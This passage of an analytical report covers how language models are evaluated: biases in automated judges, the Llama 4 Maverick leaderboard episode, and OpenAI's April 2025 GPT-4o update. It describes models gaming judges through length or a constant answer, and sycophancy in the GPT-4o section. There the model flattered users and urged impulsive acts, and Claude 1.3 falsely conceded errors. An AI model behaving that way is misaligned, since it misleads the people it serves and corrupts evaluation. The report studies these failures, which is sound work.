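The correction made win rates less sensitive to instructions about length. The spread across the three instructions fell from 25% to 10% of a model's average win rate. The gap between concise and detailed responses shrank from 41.4 to 9.7 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo but grew from 5.4 to 6.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some gap may be legitimate, since a detailed response can be more useful. Arena later applied the same kind of correction to human votes.

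Controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Open models with preference training lost the most places, which fits the suspicion that some had learned to exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers. Researchers later showed that, even with length controlled, giving the same uninformative answer to every prompt could earn a high score.

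High rank correlations can also hide a test's inability to separate similar models. LMSYS compared three automated tests on 20 of Arena's top models.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval with length correction | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per model | $10 | $10 | $25 |
| Rank correlation with Arena | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Pairs of models separated with 95% confidence | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |

MT-Bench matched Arena's order about as well as AlpacaEval did, but could confidently separate only about 43 of the 190 pairs of models. AlpacaEval's correlation was also lower on these models than across the 38, as expected when models are closer in quality. LMSYS developed Arena-Hard, so it had an interest in that test doing well.

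### AutoEval, a judge trained on votes

AutoEval, the source of Arena's early scores for new models, uses a reward model trained on millions of the site's votes and produces a ranking in under an hour. It works in four steps, which Arena describes as follows:

1. It samples real prompts and responses from recent battles.
2. The new model writes its own response to each prompt.
3. The reward model scores both responses, and the difference between the scores becomes a probability that a voter would prefer the new model's response.
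4. Arena combines these probabilities with human votes for the other models and calculates the ratings as usual.

AlpacaEval uses a fixed set of prompts and compares every model with the same reference model. AutoEval uses current prompts, compares each model with many others, and updates its scores as human votes arrive.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate models released after that date. The rank correlation with the later live ratings was above 0.98, and most automated scores fell well within the live scores' confidence intervals. Accuracy on pairs of models is more informative, because a few very strong and very weak models can raise a rank correlation. Among more than 40 models, AutoEval identified the better of two over 90% of the time when their live ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they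 differed by more than 15. This is impressive, because a 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 51.4%. However, Arena was testing its own product, and the models came from a short period.

Arena reports that the reward model predicts human votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. This may be because the reward model was trained on voters' choices, whereas general-purpose judges have to infer what voters want. But those choices include mistakes, and if voters miss an error in a calculation, a reward model that predicts their votes perfectly will also reward answers that contain it. The correlation of 0.98 shows that AutoEval agrees with Arena's voters, but not that the highest-ranked models are accurate or that other groups of users would prefer them.

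### Judges and their own responses

According to Arena, language model judges show self-preference, picking their own responses 70% more often than people do. This is a relative increase, so the gap in percentage points depends on how often people picked those responses. If people picked a model's responses in 30% of comparisons, the model would pick them in 51% when acting as judge.

Human choices are needed to tell whether a judge is biased towards its own responses, because a model that usually picks its own may simply write better ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that earlier studies relied mainly on subjective tasks, which made it difficult to distinguish harmful bias from real quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings to separate the two. They also account for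 differences in how judges and people use the rating scale, since a judge that gives every model high marks is lenient but not necessarily biased towards itself.

Ordinary mistakes can look like self-preference too. A model that gets a hard question wrong will probably also misjudge other models' answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer for the same reason it would choose another model's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* and found that only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Self-preference therefore seems to be real, but uncorrected measurements exaggerate it.

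*Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges also favour models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model, and that this is harder to detect than other biases. Many developers train on text written by a leading company's model, so a judge can be related to a competitor's product.

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the reference model, so a bias toward its own responses could affect the results. If that bias were equally strong against every opponent, all the other models would get lower win rates, but their order could stay the same. If the judge also favoured models trained on GPT-4's responses, those models would rank above better ones.

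Automated judges can favour their own responses even when authorship is disguised. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced this self-preference. But when they removed the stylistic differences between responses more thoroughly, the bias came back. They suggest that a model can recognise its own responses by their meaning as well as their wording.

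### Low accuracy on single choices

The correlations of 0.98 are for rankings of models. Studies of individual choices between responses find that automated judges agree with people much less, especially when the better response depends on taste or personal circumstances.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people like a chatbot to use what it knows about them. Its 87 participants supplied queries from their ChatGPT histories, along with information about their lives and preferences. For each query, the same model wrote two responses, one with access to some of this information and one without. The participants chose the response they would rather receive.

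On the 291 pairs for which participants had a clear preference, a GPT-5.2 judge predicted the choice 58.1% of the time, although it had access to the same personal information. Always picking the response without memories would have been right 55.0% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the judge's accuracy is nearly six points, so the judge may have been no better than this rule. Self-preference can't explain the result, because the same model wrote both responses in each pair.

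Some of the judge's errors were unavoidable, because people are not fully consistent. Ten participants repeated their judgements three days later and picked the same response in 73.9% of the cases where they originally had a clear preference. A realistic target for a judge is therefore closer to 74% than 100%. The researchers trained a model on participants' choices, and it predicted those of other participants 72.8% of the time. Its two largest weights were on the number of headings and the length of the response, so presentation mattered even when the subject was personal.

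Judges also have difficulty with creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance, describes a test with 1,800 pairs of stories, poems, adverts and other pieces in English and Chinese. The researchers removed pairs in which one text had factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or a very different length. Trained annotators then scored the remaining texts for creativity and style. Fourteen language model judges picked the annotators' preferred text 53.9% of the time on average, and the best result was 68.7%, in English.

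*Beyond Correctness* describes the average as indistinguishable from chance, which is slightly too harsh, because a judge that scored 53.9% on all 1,800 pairs would be more than three standard errors above 50%. The abstract also reports 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning, but only one of the three reached that figure, and only in English. The other two scored between 50% and 63%.

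### Random errors and systematic bias

Low accuracy on single choices is compatible with an accurate ranking if the judge's errors are random. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in a share p of comparisons, and a judge picks the preferred response with probability a. The judge reports a win for A when it recognises one of A's wins or mistakes one of B's wins for A's, so

reported win rate = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

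If A truly wins 60% of comparisons and the judge is right 60% of the time, the reported win rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. A still leads, but by much less. Detecting that lead takes about 4,900 verdicts from the judge, compared with about 190 human votes at the true 60% rate. Since an automated verdict costs very little, the judge may still be worth using.

AlpacaEval's fixed set of 805 prompts limits how small a difference it can detect. If each verdict counts as a win or a loss, a developer can reliably distinguish a reported win rate of about 55% from an even split. If the judge is right 60% of the time, that reported rate corresponds to a true win rate of 75%.

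More data doesn't help if the errors favour one model. Suppose a second judge is biased towards B's style. It is right 85% of the time when people prefer B's response but only 60% of the time when they prefer A's. Since people prefer A's response in 60% of comparisons, this judge is right 70% of the time overall, more often than the first judge. Yet it picks A in only 42% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15).

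| | Judge with random errors | Judge that favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single choices | 60% | 70% |
| A's true win rate | 60% | 60% |
| A's reported win rate | 52% | 42% |
| 95% range with 1,000 comparisons | 49% to 55% | 39% to 45% |
| 95% range with 100,000 comparisons | 51.7% to 52.3% | 41.7% to 42.3% |

With 100,000 comparisons, the first judge puts A ahead with near certainty, and the second does the same for B.

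The GPT-5.2 judge in the memory study made errors of the second kind. When the researchers combined its verdicts from both presentation orders, it agreed with participants 57.9% of the time. It picked the response that used memories in 67.2% of pairs, while participants picked that response in 45.0%. These figures imply that the judge agreed with participants about 78% of the time when they preferred the response with memories, but about 42% when they preferred the other one. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that users want the chatbot to draw on their personal information, although participants chose the other response slightly more often, and testing more queries would only make the developer more confident in that conclusion.

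Even with unbiased judges, the order of very close models is fragile. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM on how few ratings must be removed to change the top model. On Arena data, it took 9 of 49,938 ratings when language models judged and 2 of 57,477 when people did. The researchers searched for the most influential ratings, so losing a few at random would rarely change the top model. Still, a first place that depends on so few ratings is weak evidence that one model is better, with either kind of judge.

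### How to validate a judge

A developer can check for these problems by collecting fresh votes from the people who will use the system, on the kinds of prompts they send. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, provides 16,038 human preference pairs from Arena, which are convenient for comparing judges. These older votes are less useful here because they come from Arena's visitors and cover models from 2024, so they can't show whether a judge suits nurses or schoolchildren using a current model. The developer should also have some people vote twice on the same comparisons, to find out how closely even a perfect judge could match their votes.

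The results should include the judge's accuracy and, for each model, the win rates from the judge and from human votes on the same pairs. In the memory study, the gap between win rates of 67.2% and 45.0% shows the bias much more clearly than the accuracy of 57.9%.

Human votes can also correct the judge's results. *AutoEval Done Right*, which is unrelated to Arena's product, combines a small set of human labels with a large set of automated ones. In a simple version, suppose the judge that favours B compares 10,000 pairs and A wins 42% of them. People vote on another 500 pairs and A wins 61%, but when the judge compares those same pairs, A wins only 43%. The judge understated A's win rate by 18 points, so the corrected estimate is 42% plus 18 points, or 60%.

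The correction removes the bias, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human votes needed. If the judge and the voters disagree on 30% of pairs, the margin of error on the corrected estimate is about 4.6 points, slightly worse than the 4.3 points from the 500 human votes alone. If they disagree on only 10%, the margin falls to about 3 points. More refined methods give a weak judge less weight so that it doesn't widen the margin, but only a judge that agrees closely with people can replace many human votes.

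The developer should also show the judge every pair in both orders. If the judge picks whichever response is shown first both times, its verdict reflects position and should count as a tie. AlpacaEval's random ordering stops position from favouring any one model on average, but individual verdicts may still be wrong. In the memory study, using both orders barely changed the judge's accuracy, so passing this check doesn't rule out other biases.

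Whether length affects a judge's verdicts needs a separate check, using pairs of similar length or two versions of the same response. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University in which changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's verdict 36.6% of the time, and rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed it 39.4% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, but the test is easy to repeat with any judge.

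The judge should not be one of the models being compared, come from the same company as one of them, or have supplied their training data. According to Lagonsin's (2026) summary in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google's guidance on auditing judges also warns that they may score related models higher and miss incorrect or unsafe responses. When a developer can't find out what data a model was trained on, using judges from several companies at least shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of judge.

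Finally, the developer has to repeat these checks whenever the models change. Arena notes that obvious failures become rarer as models improve, so a judge has to detect subtler differences, and that users' expectations also change. A judge that could tell a good model from a poor one may not be able to separate two good ones. Repeating the checks is especially important when a model has been trained against the judge's scores, because of the risk of overoptimisation.

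## Llama 4 Maverick: a version tuned for a preference leaderboard

Developers can tune a model to human votes as well as to an automated judge. In April 2025, Meta reached second place on Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had adapted for conversation. It released a different version to the public, which did significantly worse. Arena's voters probably preferred the adapted model, but their votes were poor evidence about the one people could download.

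### Two versions of Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025 as two models that anyone could download. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the announcement gave Maverick an Arena rating of 1417, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that the rated model, which Meta had submitted to Arena as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one Meta had released.

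Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions of its models and had optimised the one on the leaderboard for chat. It also said it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a vice-president at Meta, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, according to heise online.

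Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced Arena's statement on his blog. Arena wrote that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, said it would add the downloadable version to the site, and promised rules to make evaluations fair and reproducible. The downloadable version then performed significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

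Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, gives an example of the adapted version's style. When a user asked "what time is it?", the model replied with bold text, emojis and several bulleted options, but did not answer the question.

### Private variants, sampling and data

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined how companies use Arena before they release a model. The researchers came from several universities and institutes and from Cohere, which competes on Arena with its own models. Between January and March 2025, they ran a script that started 5,864 battles and asked each model who had made it. Since Arena discards such conversations, the script should not have affected the ratings.

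The researchers attributed 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found 16 more from Meta on the image leaderboard. Asking a model who made it is not fully reliable. For example, some of Arena's own experimental systems, which pass prompts on to other companies' models, called themselves ChatGPT. Most of the 27 Meta models named Meta or Llama many times, but a few did so only once or twice.

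Arena published a score only for the model a company released, and the company could withdraw its other variants. The public therefore couldn't see how many variants a company had tried or how they had scored. The researchers couldn't see those scores either, so they can't say how much Meta gained from its 27 tests or which variant became the experimental Maverick.

Arena also showed some companies' models more often than others. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles. The highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. Chance is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, but these figures probably exaggerate the difference. Each is a company's highest value on any day, the daily samples were small (OpenAI's 34% is 34 battles out of 100), and a company with many models has more chances of an unusually high day.

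More battles also mean more data, because companies that run their own models receive every prompt Arena sends them. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters can be downloaded, together received 29.7%. Developers whose models ran on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data involving those models. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

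Arena had also stopped showing many older models. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost no battles in March and April 2025, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort ratings when the prompts change, because a retired model's rating depends on old prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. The researchers chose models with very different strengths on the two tasks, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on Arena.

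### Lucky variants and better variants

A company that tests several variants and releases the one with the highest rating may have picked one that voters really prefer, or one whose rating was high by chance. The difference matters because only a real preference will persist when new votes are collected.

Suppose ten variants are equally good. Each variant's measured rating is their shared true rating plus a random error. For evenly matched models, the standard deviation of this error is about 347/√n rating points after n votes, or about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

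The errors average zero, but the company keeps the variant with the largest one. If F(x) is the probability that one error is below x, the probability that all ten are below x is F(x)^10. For normally distributed errors, the largest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so

expected excess = 1.54 × 6.3 ≈ 10 points

The company would publish a rating about 10 points too high without having improved anything. If Arena then collected 3,000 new votes and combined them with the old ones, the expected excess would fall to 5 points, because the new votes did not affect the choice.

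With 50 equal variants, the excess is about 14 points. The paper gives 17.7 because it uses the approximation √(2 ln N), which is too high. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives about 11. All three figures are small, but similar to the gaps between many leading models.

Now suppose the true levels of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard deviation of their measured ratings is √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21, so the highest rating should be about 1.54 × 21 ≈ 32 points above the average. Real differences account for 20²/21², or about 91%, of the variance, so about 29 of the 32 points are real, and new votes would remove only the 3 that are due to luck.

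*The Leaderboard Illusion* calls all 32 points selection bias and warns that the bias does not disappear with more votes. That label is misleading, because the part that remains after more votes is a real difference in how much Arena's voters like the variants. The advantage can still be unfair to a competitor that tests only one model. In another of the paper's simulations, a company whose models were weaker on average outranked a stronger competitor by testing several and releasing the best.

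The paper's largest estimates also depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. In its summary, testing ten variants adds about 100 points, while in its main text, testing twenty adds about 50. By the calculation above, the variants' measured ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second. Neither value comes from measurements of real variants.

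The researchers also ran two experiments on Arena itself. In one, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance alone would separate identical models by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

They also submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that did well on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error (about 34 points), so voters probably did prefer one version. Submitting different versions is closer to what a company does before a release, and most of the benefit comes from finding one that voters like.

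The same is probably true of Maverick. Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants after 3,000 votes each would add only about 13 points, whereas changing a model's style can have a much larger effect. In the AlpacaEval tests, telling GPT-4 Turbo to give more detail added about 100 points on the same scale, though the judge was a language model.

### Training on Arena data

A company can also train a model on the prompts and responses it collects from Arena. To estimate the effect, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, each for 1,300 steps of 128 examples. The copies differed only in the share of examples from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

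They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each copy's responses with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers also measured accuracy on MMLU, the academic knowledge benchmark.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

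With 70% Arena data, the win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 112%. Most of the gain had already appeared at 30%. MMLU accuracy fell by 2.1 points at 30% and by only 0.6 at 70%, so it did not decline steadily as the share of Arena data grew.

The experiment shows that a model can improve greatly on a fixed set of prompts by training on material from the same source. Something similar may happen on Arena itself, where many of the new prompts users write resemble old ones. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Some of these are probably greetings and well-known puzzles, and seeing them in advance helps a model very little with other tasks.

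The researchers interpret the results as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model learned features of Arena's data that don't help elsewhere. The MMLU scores can't establish this, because practice answering users' requests may make a model more helpful without teaching it more facts. InstructGPT's raters strongly preferred it to GPT-3 even though it scored lower on some benchmarks. Having different people compare the three copies on prompts from outside Arena would be a better test.

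The source of the gain is also unclear. If the Arena examples included responses by stronger models, the copies may have improved by imitating better answers. In that case, good answers to other prompts might have helped as much. GPT-4o may also have rewarded length or formatting that the copies learned. The researchers trained each mixture only once, and they had no evidence that any particular company trained its models this way. They think their result underestimates the possible gain because they did not tune the training and large companies have more Arena data.

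### Arena's reply and the researchers' response

LMArena disputed six claims in the paper.

| Criticism | Arena's reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing can add 100 points or more | The researchers chose the spread between variants arbitrarily. Luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and new votes remove it | Correct about luck, but leaves out the gain from finding a variant voters prefer |
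| Identical models received substantially different scores | The confidence intervals overlap | Correct |
| Training on Arena data improves performance by 112% | The test was Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts and an automated judge | Correct; the effect on Arena ratings is unknown |
| Open-source models make up only 8.8% of the leaderboard | Open models make up 40.9% when the count includes open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma | Mostly a difference in definition |
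| Large companies get preferential treatment | Any company can submit as many variants as capacity allows, and Arena tested nine for Cohere in 2025 | Shows that Cohere had access, but not that every developer knew about it |
| Arena had an unstated policy on private testing | The policy had been public since March 2024 | Partly correct |

On the fourth point, the paper's estimates for open-source and open-weight models add up to 38.6% of the data, close to Arena's figure. On the last point, LMArena promised in the same reply that a future version of the policy would explicitly allow companies to test multiple variants. This suggests the existing version was unclear about this, so some developers may not have known they could do it. That would help explain why the researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

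LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the biggest companies often make several of these models. The policy is reasonable for a website, but it still gives those companies more data.

LMArena argues that any sizeable gain in Arena score must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. This is true if "better" means more popular with Arena's voters. A company that uses Arena to choose a model for programming or medical advice needs separate evidence that the model does well at those tasks.

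In a post on X, Arena said it had designed its policy to stop companies from reporting only their highest score, since it publishes a score only for the model they release. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that a company can release whichever variant scored highest. He asked Arena to state how many variants a company tested before a release and how the others scored. With those figures, readers could calculate how much of a lead might be luck and tell whether a company's models do well in general or only one of many did.

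Sara Hooker, head of Cohere's research division and one of the paper's authors, responded on X to some of LMArena's points. She told BetaKit, a technology news site, that she wanted changes to LMArena and that its ranking practices were "just bad science". The researchers asked LMArena to limit private variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every variant's score permanently. Cohere had an interest in such changes, since its Command A model was 19th in the ranking. The current version of the paper includes the confidence intervals that LMArena had said were missing and calculates the effects of identical and differing variants separately, but its summary still contains the 100-point figure.

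### Paid tests and current rules

Arena now sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks. In *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, the investor-research firm Sacra counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 publicly ranked models. Sacra says the sales create the appearance of a conflict of interest, even if the scoring is sound, but gives no evidence that paying customers receive better ratings. Still, a company that earns money from private tests has a reason not to limit their number, even if it treats every vote fairly.

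The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as of October 2026, would prohibit a repeat of the Maverick episode. Only publicly available models can appear in the ranking, except that a company can list a model up to two weeks before its general release if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

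Arena also marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after its release. This corrects for luck if the required number of votes is large, but the rules don't specify the number. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models and usually gives public models an equal chance of appearing in a battle, with some adjustments.

Arena has not adopted the researchers' main proposals. Companies can still test as many variants as its capacity allows. They receive the results privately and can withdraw a variant during the test. The rules don't require anyone to publish the number of variants tested or their scores.

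Arena has also weakened its commitment to share data. In 2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce it. In its current rules, Arena promises only "a fraction of the data", although it still says that anyone can audit the leaderboard. With only some of the votes, outsiders can check the method but may not be able to reproduce a particular rating.

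### What Maverick's votes measured

The votes for the experimental Maverick are good evidence that Arena's visitors liked it. The visitors wrote their own prompts and did not know which model they were judging, so Meta's name could not have influenced them. Some people want a chatty assistant, and a company can reasonably build one for them.

Surge AI takes a much harsher view of Arena's voters. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, which it calls wrong. But a reviewer's disagreement proves an error only when the question has a correct answer. When two people prefer different jokes or levels of detail, neither is mistaken. The more serious limitation is that most Arena votes come from short conversations. Users may enjoy emojis and enthusiasm in a first reply but tire of them by the fiftieth, and Arena's votes would not show this.

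The 1417 rating did not apply to the model Meta released, because Arena's voters had given it to a different, experimental version. A developer who downloaded Maverick because of that rating got a model that voters liked less. Even if every vote was sound, the rating was not valid evidence about the released model, and Meta was wrong to present it that way. This doesn't show that tuning for conversation made the experimental version worse at anything.

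It is unknown whether the experimental version would have served people well in other uses. The impressions of two expert users, whose needs may differ from those of most people, only hint that Arena's ranking can differ from usefulness in daily work. According to The Decoder, Andrej Karpathy, a former engineer at OpenAI and Tesla, became suspicious when a Gemini model led Arena by a wide margin but worked less well for him than Claude 3.5, which ranked much lower. Willison had a similar experience with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his usual model, which ranked 20th at the time.

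Karpathy suggested looking instead at OpenRouter, a service that lets companies switch easily between models and publishes how much they use each one. Its customers choose models for real work, so they have a reason to choose well. But their choices also reflect price, and a single large customer could change the ranking.

A direct test would compare both versions of Maverick on the same prompts, some from Arena and some from people who don't use the site, and on tasks with checkable results, such as programming. If the experimental version won only on Arena's prompts, Meta had fitted it to that site. If it won on both sets of prompts but did no better on the tasks, people in general liked the way it answered, but it was no more capable. Arena has votes on both versions, so it could at least report how much of the gap between them remains after style control.

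## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good user ratings, sycophantic behaviour

In the same month as the Maverick episode, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users who tried it before the launch had liked it. Unlike Meta, OpenAI released the same model that people had rated, so the problem was what the ratings measured.

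### The update and its withdrawal

Almost all public information about the episode comes from OpenAI, mainly from its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). For each major update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small training changes separately, combined them in one model and evaluated the result. The changes in the April update included better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations) and more recent data.

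OpenAI already combined several reward signals in reinforcement learning. One change in the update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

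### Four checks before launch

| Check | What it measured | Result | Why it missed sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of prompts: mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it at length | Some testers found it slightly "off" | Testers worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy |
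| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could cause, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Not published; the launch went ahead | A sycophantic model can harm an ordinary user who has no bad intentions |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model | These measures can rise when a model agrees more |

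In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. This check came closest to real use, but it was not independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups in the test. If people reward agreement, agreeable answers score higher in both. As with a biased automated judge, a larger test would not have removed the bias.

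OpenAI then had to choose between favourable numbers and a few testers' impressions. It launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake in the episode. The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, since a company can't cancel a launch whenever someone finds the tone odd. But OpenAI's staff had already discussed sycophancy as a risk in GPT-4o, so they could have delayed the launch to test whether the odd tone was a sign of it.

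### How thumbs-up ratings can reward agreement

People click thumbs-up or thumbs-down soon after reading a response, usually before they can find out whether the advice was good. They already know whether it was pleasant to read and whether it agreed with them, so a signal built from these clicks tends to favour agreement. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes also weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

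A made-up example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this together. Someone asks about a plan to put their savings into a business. A candid response scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, and an agreeable one scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the candid response wins. If thumbs get 30% of the weight, it still wins:

- candid: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71
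- agreeable: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

Now suppose memory lets the model tailor its praise to the user, which raises the agreeable response's thumbs score to 1.0 and its total to 0.72. Training now favours that response. With only memory or only the thumbs signal, the candid response would still have scored higher, so testing the two changes separately would not have revealed the problem.

This mechanism is OpenAI's early assessment. The company says that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It has not published a comparison of otherwise identical versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, which would be needed to establish the cause. It is also unclear how new the signal was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs data in this way for the first time, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement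 from earlier that week, describes such feedback as a normal part of training.

Data from another company support part of the explanation. *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting their beliefs, had above-average thumbs-up rates. This is a correlation in one product, but it involves the same kind of thumbs-up feedback.

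### Experiments on how people rate agreement

Researchers had described sycophancy in AI assistants 18 months before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers also analysed 15,000 human comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, using a language model to label each pair of responses on 23 features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

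They then wrote responses to 266 common misconceptions. The preference model (or reward model) used to train Claude 2 ranked a persuasive sycophantic response above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually preferred it, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment tested whether they could spot an error, not whether they liked being agreed with.

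Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when an AI agrees with them, in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US participants. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had reported two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants.

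In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether it was labelled as written by a human or an AI. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

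| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, label varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All these effects are statistically significant. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one. People rated a reply higher when it was labelled as written by a human, but labelling it as written by an AI did not protect them from its influence.

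Every participant received either endorsement or disapproval, with no neutral condition, so the results can't show how much of the difference comes from people liking praise and how much from people disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral condition because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. The study also didn't establish who was at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, in which case their lower willingness to repair the relationship was not a harm. The finding that people gave higher ratings to the chatbot that took their side doesn't depend on who was at fault.

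The paper also compares 11 models with people. On general advice questions, human advisers endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so "48% more". This probably means 48 percentage points, because the chart labels each model with its difference from 39%. The models would then be at about 87%, compared with 58% if the increase were relative.

### Sycophancy in newer models

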